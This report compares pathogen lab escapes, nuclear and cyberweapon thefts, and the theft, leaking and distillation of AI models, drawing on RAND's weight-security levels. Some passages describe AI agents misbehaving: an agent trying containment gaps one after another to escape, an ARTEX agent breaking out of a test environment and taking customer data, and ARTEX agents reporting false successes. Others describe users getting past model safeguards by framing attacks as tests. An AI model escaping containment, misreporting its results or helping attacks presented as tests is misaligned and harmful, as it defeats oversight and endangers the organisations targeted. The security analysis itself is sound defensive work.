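In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Inglesby opposed experiments that might make new pandemic viruses. They estimated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic for each year a biosafety level 3 laboratory does such work. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who had done such experiments with bird flu, calculated that his own would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is 3 million to 33 million times as high as his. *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes both figures from a summary by Daniel Rozell.

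Both sides used US government reports for 2004 to 2010. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives totals of 639 reported releases and 11 laboratory infections, with no deaths and no spread to other people. Fouchier considered these reports the best guide to modern practice. None of the infections was viral, and his laboratory had further precautions. In *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets* (2015), he says staff handle animals in pairs, use closed cabinets and have a vaccine against the strain they study.

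In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) answered that seeing no viral infections doesn't make their rate zero. By a standard statistical rule, if no infections occur in N laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N, so a thousand laboratory-years without an infection would be compatible with a rate of 0.3% a year. They added that workers had caught viruses in high-containment laboratories in other countries, and that many laboratory infections go unreported.

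A figure as low as Fouchier's also depends on protections failing independently. If a laboratory has a 0.1% chance of an accident each year, and four further protections each independently stop 99% of the accidents that reach them, an accident gets past all four about once in 100 billion years. But if one accident in a thousand defeats all four at once, the expected time falls to about a million years. These numbers are invented, but the Singapore infection shows how one mistake can undermine several precautions, since a vaccine against the expected virus is no help if the vial also contains a different one.

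There is also disagreement about how often an infected worker starts an outbreak. Only one of the six SARS infections spread to other people. Six cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that an infection usually ends with the worker and that the exceptions are too common to ignore.

Another estimate, by the research firm Gryphon Scientific, put the chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1% a year, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. If a quarter of the research takes place there, as that paper assumes, the worldwide chance is 0.008% to 0.4% a year, or 0.4% to 18% over fifty years. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that 14 laboratories were working on airborne bird flu in 2017. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, their combined chance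 of causing a pandemic would be 0.14% to 1.4% a year, which overlaps with the upper part of the worldwide range based on Gryphon's estimate.

Fouchier has a good case that a careful laboratory is safer than average, but his estimate of one pandemic in 33 billion years is not believable for the work as a whole. The chance that he overlooked something is much greater than the chance of a pandemic that he calculated.

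### Did haste cause the accidents?

Few of these cases provide much evidence about competition. The Taiwanese scientist was hurrying to catch a flight, and managers at Pirbright had years to repair the pipes. The best example of harmful haste is an American vaccine failure in 1955. Under political pressure, regulators licensed the new polio vaccine within a day, and manufacturers distributed it widely within two weeks. Some batches from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, contained live virus. In their review, Dhawan and colleagues report 164 cases of severe paralysis and ten deaths. Regulators could not check every batch and relied on the manufacturers' own tests.

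Research on possible biological weapons also expanded quickly in the United States after the anthrax attacks of 2001, and many more accidents were recorded in the following years. Manheim and Lewis think that laboratories may have followed safety rules less closely in the rush. Their simpler explanation is that more work produces more accidents even if each experiment is as safe as before. Records for those years are also better, which makes it even harder to tell whether laboratories became less careful.

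### How far the comparison with AI holds

A virus that has spread is as hard to recall as copied model weights. Once the flu kits had reached thousands of recipients, the sender had to rely on each of them to destroy the virus, much as a developer who publishes the wrong file has to rely on everyone who downloaded it to delete it.

Distance and biology limit the harm from most escapes. Anthrax almost never passes from one person to another, so the Sverdlovsk outbreak ended without spreading beyond the people exposed to the spores. Most of the 16 escapes that Blacksell and colleagues found caused no known human infections. A file of AI model weights doesn't weaken with distance as a pathogen can, although it does nothing until someone runs the model.

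Unlike a pathogen, an AI agent can also plan. If it is looking for a way to complete its task, it can try one gap in its containment after another, whereas the spores at Sverdlovsk went where the wind blew them. An agent's chance of escaping may therefore rise as it becomes more capable, which could not be predicted from accident rates in biology.

The record of laboratory accidents reveals little about the risk of theft, because thieves plan. The closest parallel is the 2001 anthrax attack, in which letters containing spores infected 22 people and killed five. Investigators concluded that the sender was a US biodefence researcher who had taken the anthrax from his own laboratory. He already had access to it, so filters and sealed cabinets did not stop him.

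Biologists have had decades to improve their safety practices, whereas AI developers have had only a few years to develop equivalent ones. The US biological weapons programme had 423 infections between 1943 and 1969, or about 16 a year, and for much of that time it lacked modern safety cabinets and vaccines. Recent government reports on dangerous pathogens show one or two infections a year nationwide. The two figures cover different kinds of work, but they suggest that practice and better equipment can greatly reduce the rate. Standards remain uneven, and *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* argues for common international rules on certification.

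Doctors can also protect people after a pathogen escapes. When a researcher in the United States died of plague in 2009, 92 contacts received preventive drugs, according to *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*. In 1971, smallpox from a Soviet weapons test reached a city on the Aral Sea. The authorities stopped the outbreak by quarantining thousands of people and vaccinating more than 50,000. Software companies can repair a flaw that an escaped AI agent is using, but the agent or its next user can look for another. No repair protects computers against every attack a model could make.

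Thefts of AI models may also be harder to detect. Most of the escapes described here became known because people or animals fell ill, and the age of a virus strain helped investigators trace two of them. A stolen copy of a model causes no illness that would reveal the theft, so the gap between actual and reported leaks could be even wider than in Belgium's laboratories.

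## Weapons secrets and hacking tools that were stolen, leaked or published

Governments discovered some of the most important thefts of weapons secrets only years after they happened. Archives and court cases have since revealed a good deal about these thefts, including how much a recipient can do with a stolen secret, which accident records can't show. The best-documented cases involve nuclear technology and hacking tools.

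### Spies at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, joined the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944 as part of the British delegation, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). British officials had cleared him for secret work despite a report that he was a communist, because wartime projects badly needed physicists. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, who at 19 was the youngest scientist on the project, had sent the Soviets secrets before Fuchs did, Smithsonian Magazine reports. The Federation of American Scientists believes that such spies did not act for money, and that some may have wanted to stop one country from monopolizing the bomb.

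The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Klaus Fuchs handed over a description of it. Max Perutz, a molecular biologist in Britain, recalls in the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* that he and his colleagues could not understand how Soviet scientists had needed no more time to build the bomb than the best physicists of Europe and America.

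The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that the spies together saved the Soviet programme about two years. History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* calls two years a conservative figure for Fuchs alone, while MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb* gives one to two years for all the espionage. The last two are popular histories, and none of the three shows how the estimates were made. If two years is right, the theft shortened a six-year project by a third.

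The saving could be smaller, because a design only saves time if the programme would otherwise have had to wait for one. The Soviet Union also had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium from its fuel, and its first production reactor did not start until 1948. Lavrenty Beria, the security chief who ran the programme, suspected the stolen papers might be a trick, so he had Soviet scientists check the results themselves. The United States also gave away some information by publishing a general account of its project in August 1945.

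Decoded Soviet cables led investigators to Fuchs in 1949. He confessed and served nine years of a 14-year sentence. Hall denied everything when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and prosecutors could not use the cables in court without revealing that the United States could read them (Gusterson, 2023). Pruitt writes that the release of the cables in the mid-1990s revealed Hall as a spy, about fifty years after the theft. Perhaps ten other spies remain unknown, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

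A theft can speed up the victim's weapons program as well as the thief's. Four days after Fuchs confessed, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists leaves open whether the spying influenced that order, but says it definitely influenced his next one.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Urenco does this in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin at very high speed. These dual-use machines can make either reactor fuel or material for bombs. Khan copied centrifuge designs and a list of parts suppliers, and left for Pakistan in December 1975.

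The list of suppliers may have been as useful as the drawings. Pakistan could not make many of the parts, so Khan's agents bought pumps, valves and special steel from European companies that wanted the business. Export controls did not yet cover many of these items. Commercial competition helped the weapon spread after the theft by giving Khan willing suppliers. Pakistan enriched its first uranium in 1978, could probably build a bomb by the mid-1980s and tested several in 1998.

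Khan later used his purchasing network to sell the technology to other states:

- **Iran** bought drawings and sample parts in 1987 and more equipment in the mid-1990s. It announced in April 2006 that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade in a chain of 164 centrifuges.
- **Libya** ordered centrifuges in 1997 and later received drawings of a nuclear warhead. When it gave up its programme in December 2003, it had only a few machines installed and had not enriched any uranium.
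- **North Korea** received nearly two dozen centrifuges, according to Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president at the time of Khan's exposure. In November 2010 it showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a plant that, its engineers told him, held 2,000.

Some of this delay was political, since Iran suspended enrichment for part of the period under diplomatic pressure. North Korea may have had an earlier plant that outsiders never saw, in which case its delay was shorter. Libya is the clearest case of a buyer with money and designs but too few engineers to use them.

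In October 2003, American and European officials diverted a German-owned ship, the BBC China, to an Italian port. They found thousands of centrifuge parts on board that a Malaysian factory had made for Libya. Western intelligence agencies had already recruited people inside the network, and Libya had begun secret talks with Britain and the United States, so the seizure was only one reason the network collapsed. Libya handed over its equipment and papers, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

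The United States flew Libya's centrifuge parts to Tennessee, but digital files were harder to recover. Investigators found electronic bomb designs on computers belonging to the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers in A.Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network. The Swiss government destroyed its copies, but inspectors could not find out who else had them.

### Stuxnet

In June 2010, a Belarusian security company discovered Stuxnet, a worm, or program that copies itself between computers. It targeted Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, where the centrifuges were based on Khan's designs. The worm changed the centrifuges' speed while operators saw normal readings, and outside analysts estimate that it broke about 1,000 of them. Most researchers attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted responsibility.

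Stuxnet spread far beyond Natanz. By late September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 40% of them outside Iran. The worm escaped without anyone stealing it, presumably because its developers had made it spread aggressively enough to reach computers with no internet connection. It did little damage elsewhere because it sabotaged only equipment set up like that at Natanz. Its developers had also programmed it to stop spreading in June 2012. Every copy contained both limits, so they still worked after the worm escaped.

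Other people still learned from Stuxnet's code. Stuxnet used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft did not know about, and criminals were using the same flaw within days of its disclosure in July 2010. Microsoft released a fix in August, but the Russian security company Kaspersky still found many attacks using the flaw in 2016. No publicly known attack has reused the part of Stuxnet that damaged centrifuges. An attacker would have to rewrite that part for another plant, which requires detailed knowledge of the plant's machinery.

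### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the tools. Their most damaging release, on 14 April 2017, included several exploits (programs that use a flaw in other software to break into a computer), one of which worked on many versions of Windows.

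On 12 May, 28 days later, the WannaCry worm used that exploit to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It locked their files and displayed a ransom demand. English hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments, and the British government put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of worldwide damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

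NotPetya followed on 27 June, 74 days after the release. The attackers, whom Western governments identify as Russian military officers, aimed it at Ukraine, but it also paralysed international companies such as the shipping line Maersk. A White House assessment put the damage at $10 billion. NotPetya combined the NSA exploits with other methods of spreading, so not all of that damage is due to the leak.

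An earlier version of WannaCry, which lacked the leaked NSA exploit, had infected only a handful of organisations that spring. The attackers already had software to lock files and collect ransoms, and the leak gave them a way to spread it around the world.

Microsoft had released a patch in March, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, and WannaCry mostly hit organisations that had not installed it. The damage therefore resulted from these organisations' delay in installing the patch as well as from the leak.

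Others can also capture a cyberweapon when its owner uses it. Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of some NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. The group may have reconstructed the tools after observing an NSA attack, much as engineers copy a captured drone.

### An executive who sold exploits

Peter Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US and allied governments. He had previously worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, according to iTnews' *Seven years' prison for Australian who sold zero-days to Russia*. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker, and sold them to Operation Zero. This Russian broker publicly offers such tools to the Russian government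 and other customers.

A federal judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026). He received up to $4 million in cryptocurrency for the sale, which cost L3Harris an estimated $35 million. L3Harris had commercial reasons to guard its secrets, but the man in charge of the division was still able to steal them. Competition among buyers also creates a market for stolen tools. Operation Zero has offered up to $20 million for tools that break into phones, according to The Hacker News' *Defense Contractor Employee Jailed for Selling 8 Zero-Days to Russian Broker* (2026).

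The US Treasury says that Operation Zero sold the tools to at least one unauthorised user, and a federal prosecutor said that they could have given Russia access to millions of devices. Neither statement shows that anyone used them in an attack. Williams's contracts included regular payments for follow-on support, so the broker seems to have expected the exploits to need maintenance. An exploit stops working on a device once its owner installs a patch for the flaw.

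### ARTEX, a tool that its author tried to withdraw

ARTEX is a framework for penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a client's network, with the client's permission, to find its weaknesses. A user called Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub on 26 July 2026. An operator sets a goal, and several AI agents plan and carry out the attack. ARTEX contains no model of its own, so users must connect it to one, such as DeepSeek, Claude or GPT.

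Criminals were using ARTEX by August. On 7 October, the security company CrowdStrike reported an ARTEX attack on a South Korean finance company. The next day, the developer took down the code, which had been public for 74 days, and announced that ARTEX would become closed source and that "no further versions will be released to the public" (quoted in Phillips, 2026, *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*).

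By then, GitHub users had made more than 12,000 forks, which are copies in other people's accounts, according to Google researchers cited in Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, estimates that the project collected only 1,500 to 2,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, in ten weeks. Popular projects usually have more stars than forks, so many of the copies may be automatic, and the total does not show how many attackers had the tool. Even a few hundred copies would have been enough to keep it available after its withdrawal.

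Copies continued to change after the author stopped work. The security company Infrawatch had found more than 130 variants by 24 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026). Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership of ARTEX that month and began selling a professional version, but that Microsoft does not link the company to any attacks.

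The FBI alert also cites a count of more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles, the control panels from which people direct the agents. Anyone could reach these consoles over the internet in early November. The true number of installations is probably higher, because others sit behind firewalls, but the count also includes duplicates. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that the scanning company Censys found 1,465 of these consoles. About 650 were in two blocks of identical machines, which left roughly 815 that looked distinct. Some belonged to legitimate testers, but nobody knows how many.

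### Attacks attributed to ARTEX

The evidence for individual attacks varies in quality. The best-supported ones are:

- **South Korean financial institutions.** Attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people, according to the FBI. CrowdStrike thinks that a 26-year-old in China was probably responsible.
- **ConnectWise, an American software supplier.** Microsoft blames Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. The FBI says that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) points out that this is the number of systems where the attackers tried to sign in, not the number of confirmed breaches.
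- **More than 200 organisations in 11 days.** CrowdStrike attributes this campaign to a group linked to China that it calls Vapor Panda. It confirmed that the attackers got inside nine of the targets, or fewer than one in twenty.

Press reports also link ARTEX to a breach of an unclassified system used by the CIA, but it is unclear who the attackers were or how they got in, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026). An FBI official told ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) that ARTEX did not appear to be connected to the mid-November failures at American banks, airports and email services. By the end of November, Microsoft had named six groups using the tool, including Chinese and North Korean state hackers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had also seen criminals use ARTEX and similar tools against federal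 agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators, according to the Czech news report *Hackeři získali s AI nebezpečnou výhodu. Americké úřady vydaly varování* from Centrum.cz.

ARTEX mainly saves its users labour. Microsoft found no new methods of attack in it, but some intrusions took under three hours from the choice of target to extensive control. The security company Check Point found attackers running large campaigns for a few hundred dollars, though the agents sometimes failed and reported successes that had not happened. A person still directed Vapor Panda's campaign at important points. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* quotes a Google researcher who had seen no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement.

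The ARTEX case is a good test of whether a published tool can be recalled, because the author cooperated and acted within a day of a public report of misuse. The author still could not withdraw the tool. An earlier withdrawal would have left fewer copies, but attackers had begun using ARTEX within about a month. Because the author published ARTEX deliberately, the case is not evidence of how often developers lose control of tools they are trying to protect.

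ARTEX users still need an AI model, so model providers have some control over them. Attackers have weakened this control by choosing models that rarely refuse. The FBI says ARTEX users most often chose DeepSeek's Flash models, partly because these had no noticeable safeguards when users described an attack as a test. Other attackers steal access to AI services. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that Amazon found groups using stolen keys for these services to pay for the search for more keys. No provider can cut off attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

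The damage that would have happened without ARTEX is harder to estimate. Attackers were also using PentAGI, HexStrike and Cairn, which do similar work, so some would have chosen another tool. ARTEX also helps defenders. WorkOS, a software company, began testing its own systems with ARTEX after a researcher's ARTEX agent got out of a test environment and took customer data.

### Why software spreads faster than physical weapons

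| What got out | Route | Time until use | What recipients still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium bomb design | Spies | 4 years to a Soviet test | Uranium, reactors, a plutonium plant |
| Urenco centrifuge designs | Employee | About 10 years to a Pakistani bomb | Parts, factories, engineers, a bomb design |
| Khan's centrifuges, Iran | Sale | 19 years to a working chain | More parts, factories, engineers |
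| Khan's centrifuges, Libya | Sale | Never used | Trained engineers, most of the plant |
| Windows flaw in Stuxnet | Escape | Days after disclosure | A harmful program to spread |
| NSA exploits | Unknown, then publication | 28 days to WannaCry | A harmful program to spread |
| Williams's exploits | Sale by an insider | Unknown | Continuing support |
| ARTEX | Publication | Within about a month | An AI model and some servers |

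The times in the table measure different things. A nuclear test comes at the end of an industrial project, whereas a first cyberattack may be small. The software cases are also famous because someone used the tools, so a stolen exploit that nobody used would probably not be on the list. But the gap between weeks and years is too wide for these problems to fully explain.

Stuxnet suggests that how easily a stolen tool spreads depends more on how much work the recipient must do to use it than on whether it is software. Criminals could quickly reuse the Windows flaw that Stuxnet exploited because millions of computers had it, while the code for sabotaging centrifuges was useful only to someone who knew how another plant worked. For the same reason, a stolen AI model that can run on ordinary rented hardware should spread more like the NSA exploits, and one that needs a large data centre should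 spread more slowly.

Drones are probably harder to copy than hacking tools but easier than nuclear weapons, because building one takes parts and skilled people but no enriched uranium. The decades that A. Q. Khan's customers needed are therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to copy a captured drone.

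## Theft and copying of AI models

Few thefts of complete AI models are publicly known, although a stolen model could spread as quickly as the leaked hacking tools did. In the two best-documented leaks, the developer had already given the files to people outside the company.

### Two leaks of complete weights

In February 2023, Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to each other. Meta asked some websites to remove their copies, but no central server held the file. Hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops.

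In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model leaked by an employee of one of the company's early customers. Mistral had put a watermark in the files. A watermark can help identify the source of a leak, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the copy.

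The American research institute RAND (2024) counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The leaks, of Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model, are good evidence that nobody can recall a copy, but they are little evidence of how much harm a leak could do. Both models were weak by present standards, and Meta itself published LLaMA's successor for download in July 2023. Commercial pressure may have contributed to the Mistral leak, since the company was sharing the model with customers, but Meta had shared LLaMA for research.

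Since then, few thefts of model weights have become public, according to Alper's autumn 2026 Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

### Stolen know-how

Early in 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and took details of how the company designed its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. In April 2023, managers told the staff about the intrusion but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024.

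Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents between May 2022 and April 2023. He pasted the text into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still working at Google, he was setting up an AI company in China. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

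Ding and A. Q. Khan both used access that their jobs gave them, and both took documents describing machines that a recipient would still have to build.

### Break-ins at companies that host models

Many businesses pay another company to run AI models for them, which puts copies of their models and data on that company's computers. Researchers from the security company Wiz tested three of these services, including Hugging Face, and broke into all of them. They uploaded malicious models that escaped from containers, the software partitions that keep customers apart, which gave the researchers access to other customers' models and data. The researchers reported the flaws and the services fixed them, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024).

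Criminals broke into another host, Fireworks AI, twice in October 2026. The company runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October, it found that someone had used its internal credentials to read customers' stored passwords and keys. It first said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models. It later added that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*.

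The second break-in began at a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. On 24 October, the attackers moved from there into Fireworks' development systems and gained access to tens of thousands of files, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. Inc. Russia reports that a company statement of 9 November listed model weights among the compromised data. If so, the attackers stole weights, but probably not those of a leading developer's secret model, because companies use Fireworks mainly to run and adapt models that anyone can already download.

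The breach also spread to Fireworks' customers. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to some of its stored data. David (2026) explains in *Fireworks AI Breach* that this key opened records from coding agents, and that those records contained more passwords. The attacker used these to put a tampered version of a popular extension in Cursor's marketplace. The ride-hailing company Uber had to notify almost 150,000 drivers that someone had taken their personal data. The attacker had used valid credentials, and Uber's alerts did not go off.

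Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for AI developers that reported security incidents between October and early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Wiz found neither a shared flaw nor enough evidence to blame a single group. Fireworks believes the attackers mainly wanted to use AI models at other people's expense. In two cases that Wiz traced, someone tested the stolen keys within 30 minutes. Four days later, someone used one of the keys to make about 800,000 calls to Amazon's AI service in 30 hours. The other key was used for about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, more than a million of which succeeded. At list prices, the two cases together cost over $100,000.

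Thieves who only want to use a powerful model may have little reason to steal its weights, because a stolen API key is easier to get and they don't need hardware to run the model. But the key's owner can cancel it, and the developer's safeguards still apply to whoever uses it, so someone who wants lasting access without refusals needs the weights.

### Distillation

In distillation, one model, called the student, learns from answers supplied by another, called the teacher. This requires no break-in or stolen key.

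Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, says that people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba sent Claude about 28.8 million queries through nearly 25,000 false accounts. That averages about 1,150 queries per account, which a busy programmer could send, so an individual account might not look suspicious.

If each answer contained 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the collection would total about 29 billion tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion, roughly 500 times as many. Because 29 billion tokens is too few to teach a model language from scratch, the student must already be a competent model.

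Much smaller collections can improve particular skills, though. In 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its own reasoning model, R1. One of these smaller models solved 72.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by trial and error, the model solved 47%. DeepSeek could see R1's full reasoning, whereas American developers usually show customers only a summary of their models' reasoning.

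In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the models' output because it imitated ChatGPT's confident style, but the models had gained little in factual accuracy or on tasks that the training data did not cover.

A student therefore learns mostly what its owner thought to ask about. The owner doesn't get the teacher's weights, its training data or the experiments that led to its training method, and may have to return to the teacher for the next improvement. The student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data includes refusals, and the owner can filter those out. RAND lists distillation separately from model extraction, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct a model's weights from its outputs.

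### The dispute over Chinese models

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the US government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly used American models to build it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on companies that do this. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that China denied its developers had used distillation unfairly and threatened to retaliate against any penalties.

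In September, three US agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China claimed in a report that much of China's apparent progress in AI depends on capabilities taken from American models. They said federal investigations had found that major Chinese developers used false accounts and proxy networks, which hide where a query comes from.

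The evidence that Chinese companies collected outputs is stronger than the evidence about how much they gained from them. The number of queries shows how much a company collected but not how much its model improved. Measuring the improvement would require training the model with and without the collected outputs, which outsiders can't do. The accusers also have interests in the dispute. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says the company is lobbying to hold them back. Chinese companies have just as much reason to deny the accusations.

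Distillation strengthens the race argument in one respect, because rivals can copy part of a model even if its developer protects the weights perfectly. To stop them completely, the developer would have to stop selling access, which is how it makes money. Stricter limits on queries would slow rivals but also inconvenience honest customers.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of leading AI companies. It lists 38 methods, which it calls attack vectors, that could help someone steal weights. They fall into nine categories:

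- running unauthorised code on the developer's computers;
- stealing or guessing passwords;
- breaking the system that checks who has access;
- getting around that system, for example by finding a less protected copy;
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation;
- reaching isolated networks or eavesdropping on equipment;
- physical break-ins, up to a military takeover;
- attacks through suppliers;
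- bribing, blackmailing or planting employees.

Attackers have already used the great majority of these methods against real targets. Some are inexpensive. For example, a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180. An attack from any one category can also succeed on its own, so excellent software security does not stop a cleaner from stealing a disk. Mistral's model leaked from a customer's copy, and better security on the company's own servers would not have prevented it.

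RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the skill and resources behind an operation. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop one more class, and lists the minimum measures it expects each level to require. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Two-step login, regular software updates, access logs, basic staff training |
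| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers only, a record of every copy, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the weights are in use, four layers |
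| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network cut off from the outside world, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much priority a state gives to stealing the model. The leading agencies can carry out SL4-type operations more than a hundred times a year, but they reserve their best people and tools for a handful of targets. RAND's experts judged that states could use eight of the 38 attack methods but less capable attackers probably could not, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook those eight.

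The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

### Slowing down a thief

Another argument was that limits on outgoing data can slow theft, because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes and the model sends out a million answers a day of 5 kilobytes each. If the hardware allows only that much outgoing data, an intruder who took over the entire connection would need 400 days to send the weights. A service that sends a billion such answers a day needs a thousand times the capacity, so the same theft would take less than ten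 hours.

These numbers are invented, but they show why experts could disagree. A strict limit works well for a research computer but less well for a popular product. The developer can set a separate limit for each machine, but an intruder may then take different parts of the file from different machines.

RAND also provides some evidence for the trade-off between safety and speed in models of technology races. It expects companies to sacrifice much more productivity and convenience to reach SL4 than to reach the lower levels. The measures that would reduce productivity most were also the most controversial among the experts. SL1, by contrast, consists largely of products and settings available to any company. Competition is therefore more likely to discourage companies from protecting their models against states than against ordinary criminals, because only protection against states slows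 researchers down much.

According to RAND, SL5 was out of reach in 2024, partly because some of the equipment did not exist. In May 2026, specialists published the first version of a standard for it. To keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, they concentrated on buildings, hardware and other things that take years to plan. They suspect that private companies will need help from governments in some areas.

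### Guarding what people know

A developer can keep a model's weights on a few locked servers, but its employees know the methods and can reveal them elsewhere. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's framework to techniques and design knowledge, and identify 44 ways to obtain them, including glancing at someone's screen and hearing an unguarded conversation at a conference.

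Such knowledge can replace a great deal of hardware. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole two years' worth of methods could in theory match the victim's results with one-eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need. In practice, the saving would be smaller, because the rival would already know some of the methods from published papers.

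Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, dividing up the work so that few people know a complete method. The first two levels of their five-level scale add little to normal good practice. The third adds formal classification of documents and closer monitoring for insider threats. The fourth and fifth could require isolated buildings, government-style background checks, and restrictions on travel and remote work.

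These restrictions would probably disrupt research more than equivalent protection for weights, because they limit the everyday conversations in which researchers learn from each other. A developer racing a rival has a particularly strong reason to avoid them, so it may secure its weights well but continue to leak its methods.

### How secure are developers now?

RAND's 2024 report does not grade individual companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cautiously guess, without an audit, that most leading developers may already follow practices close to those of the lower levels.

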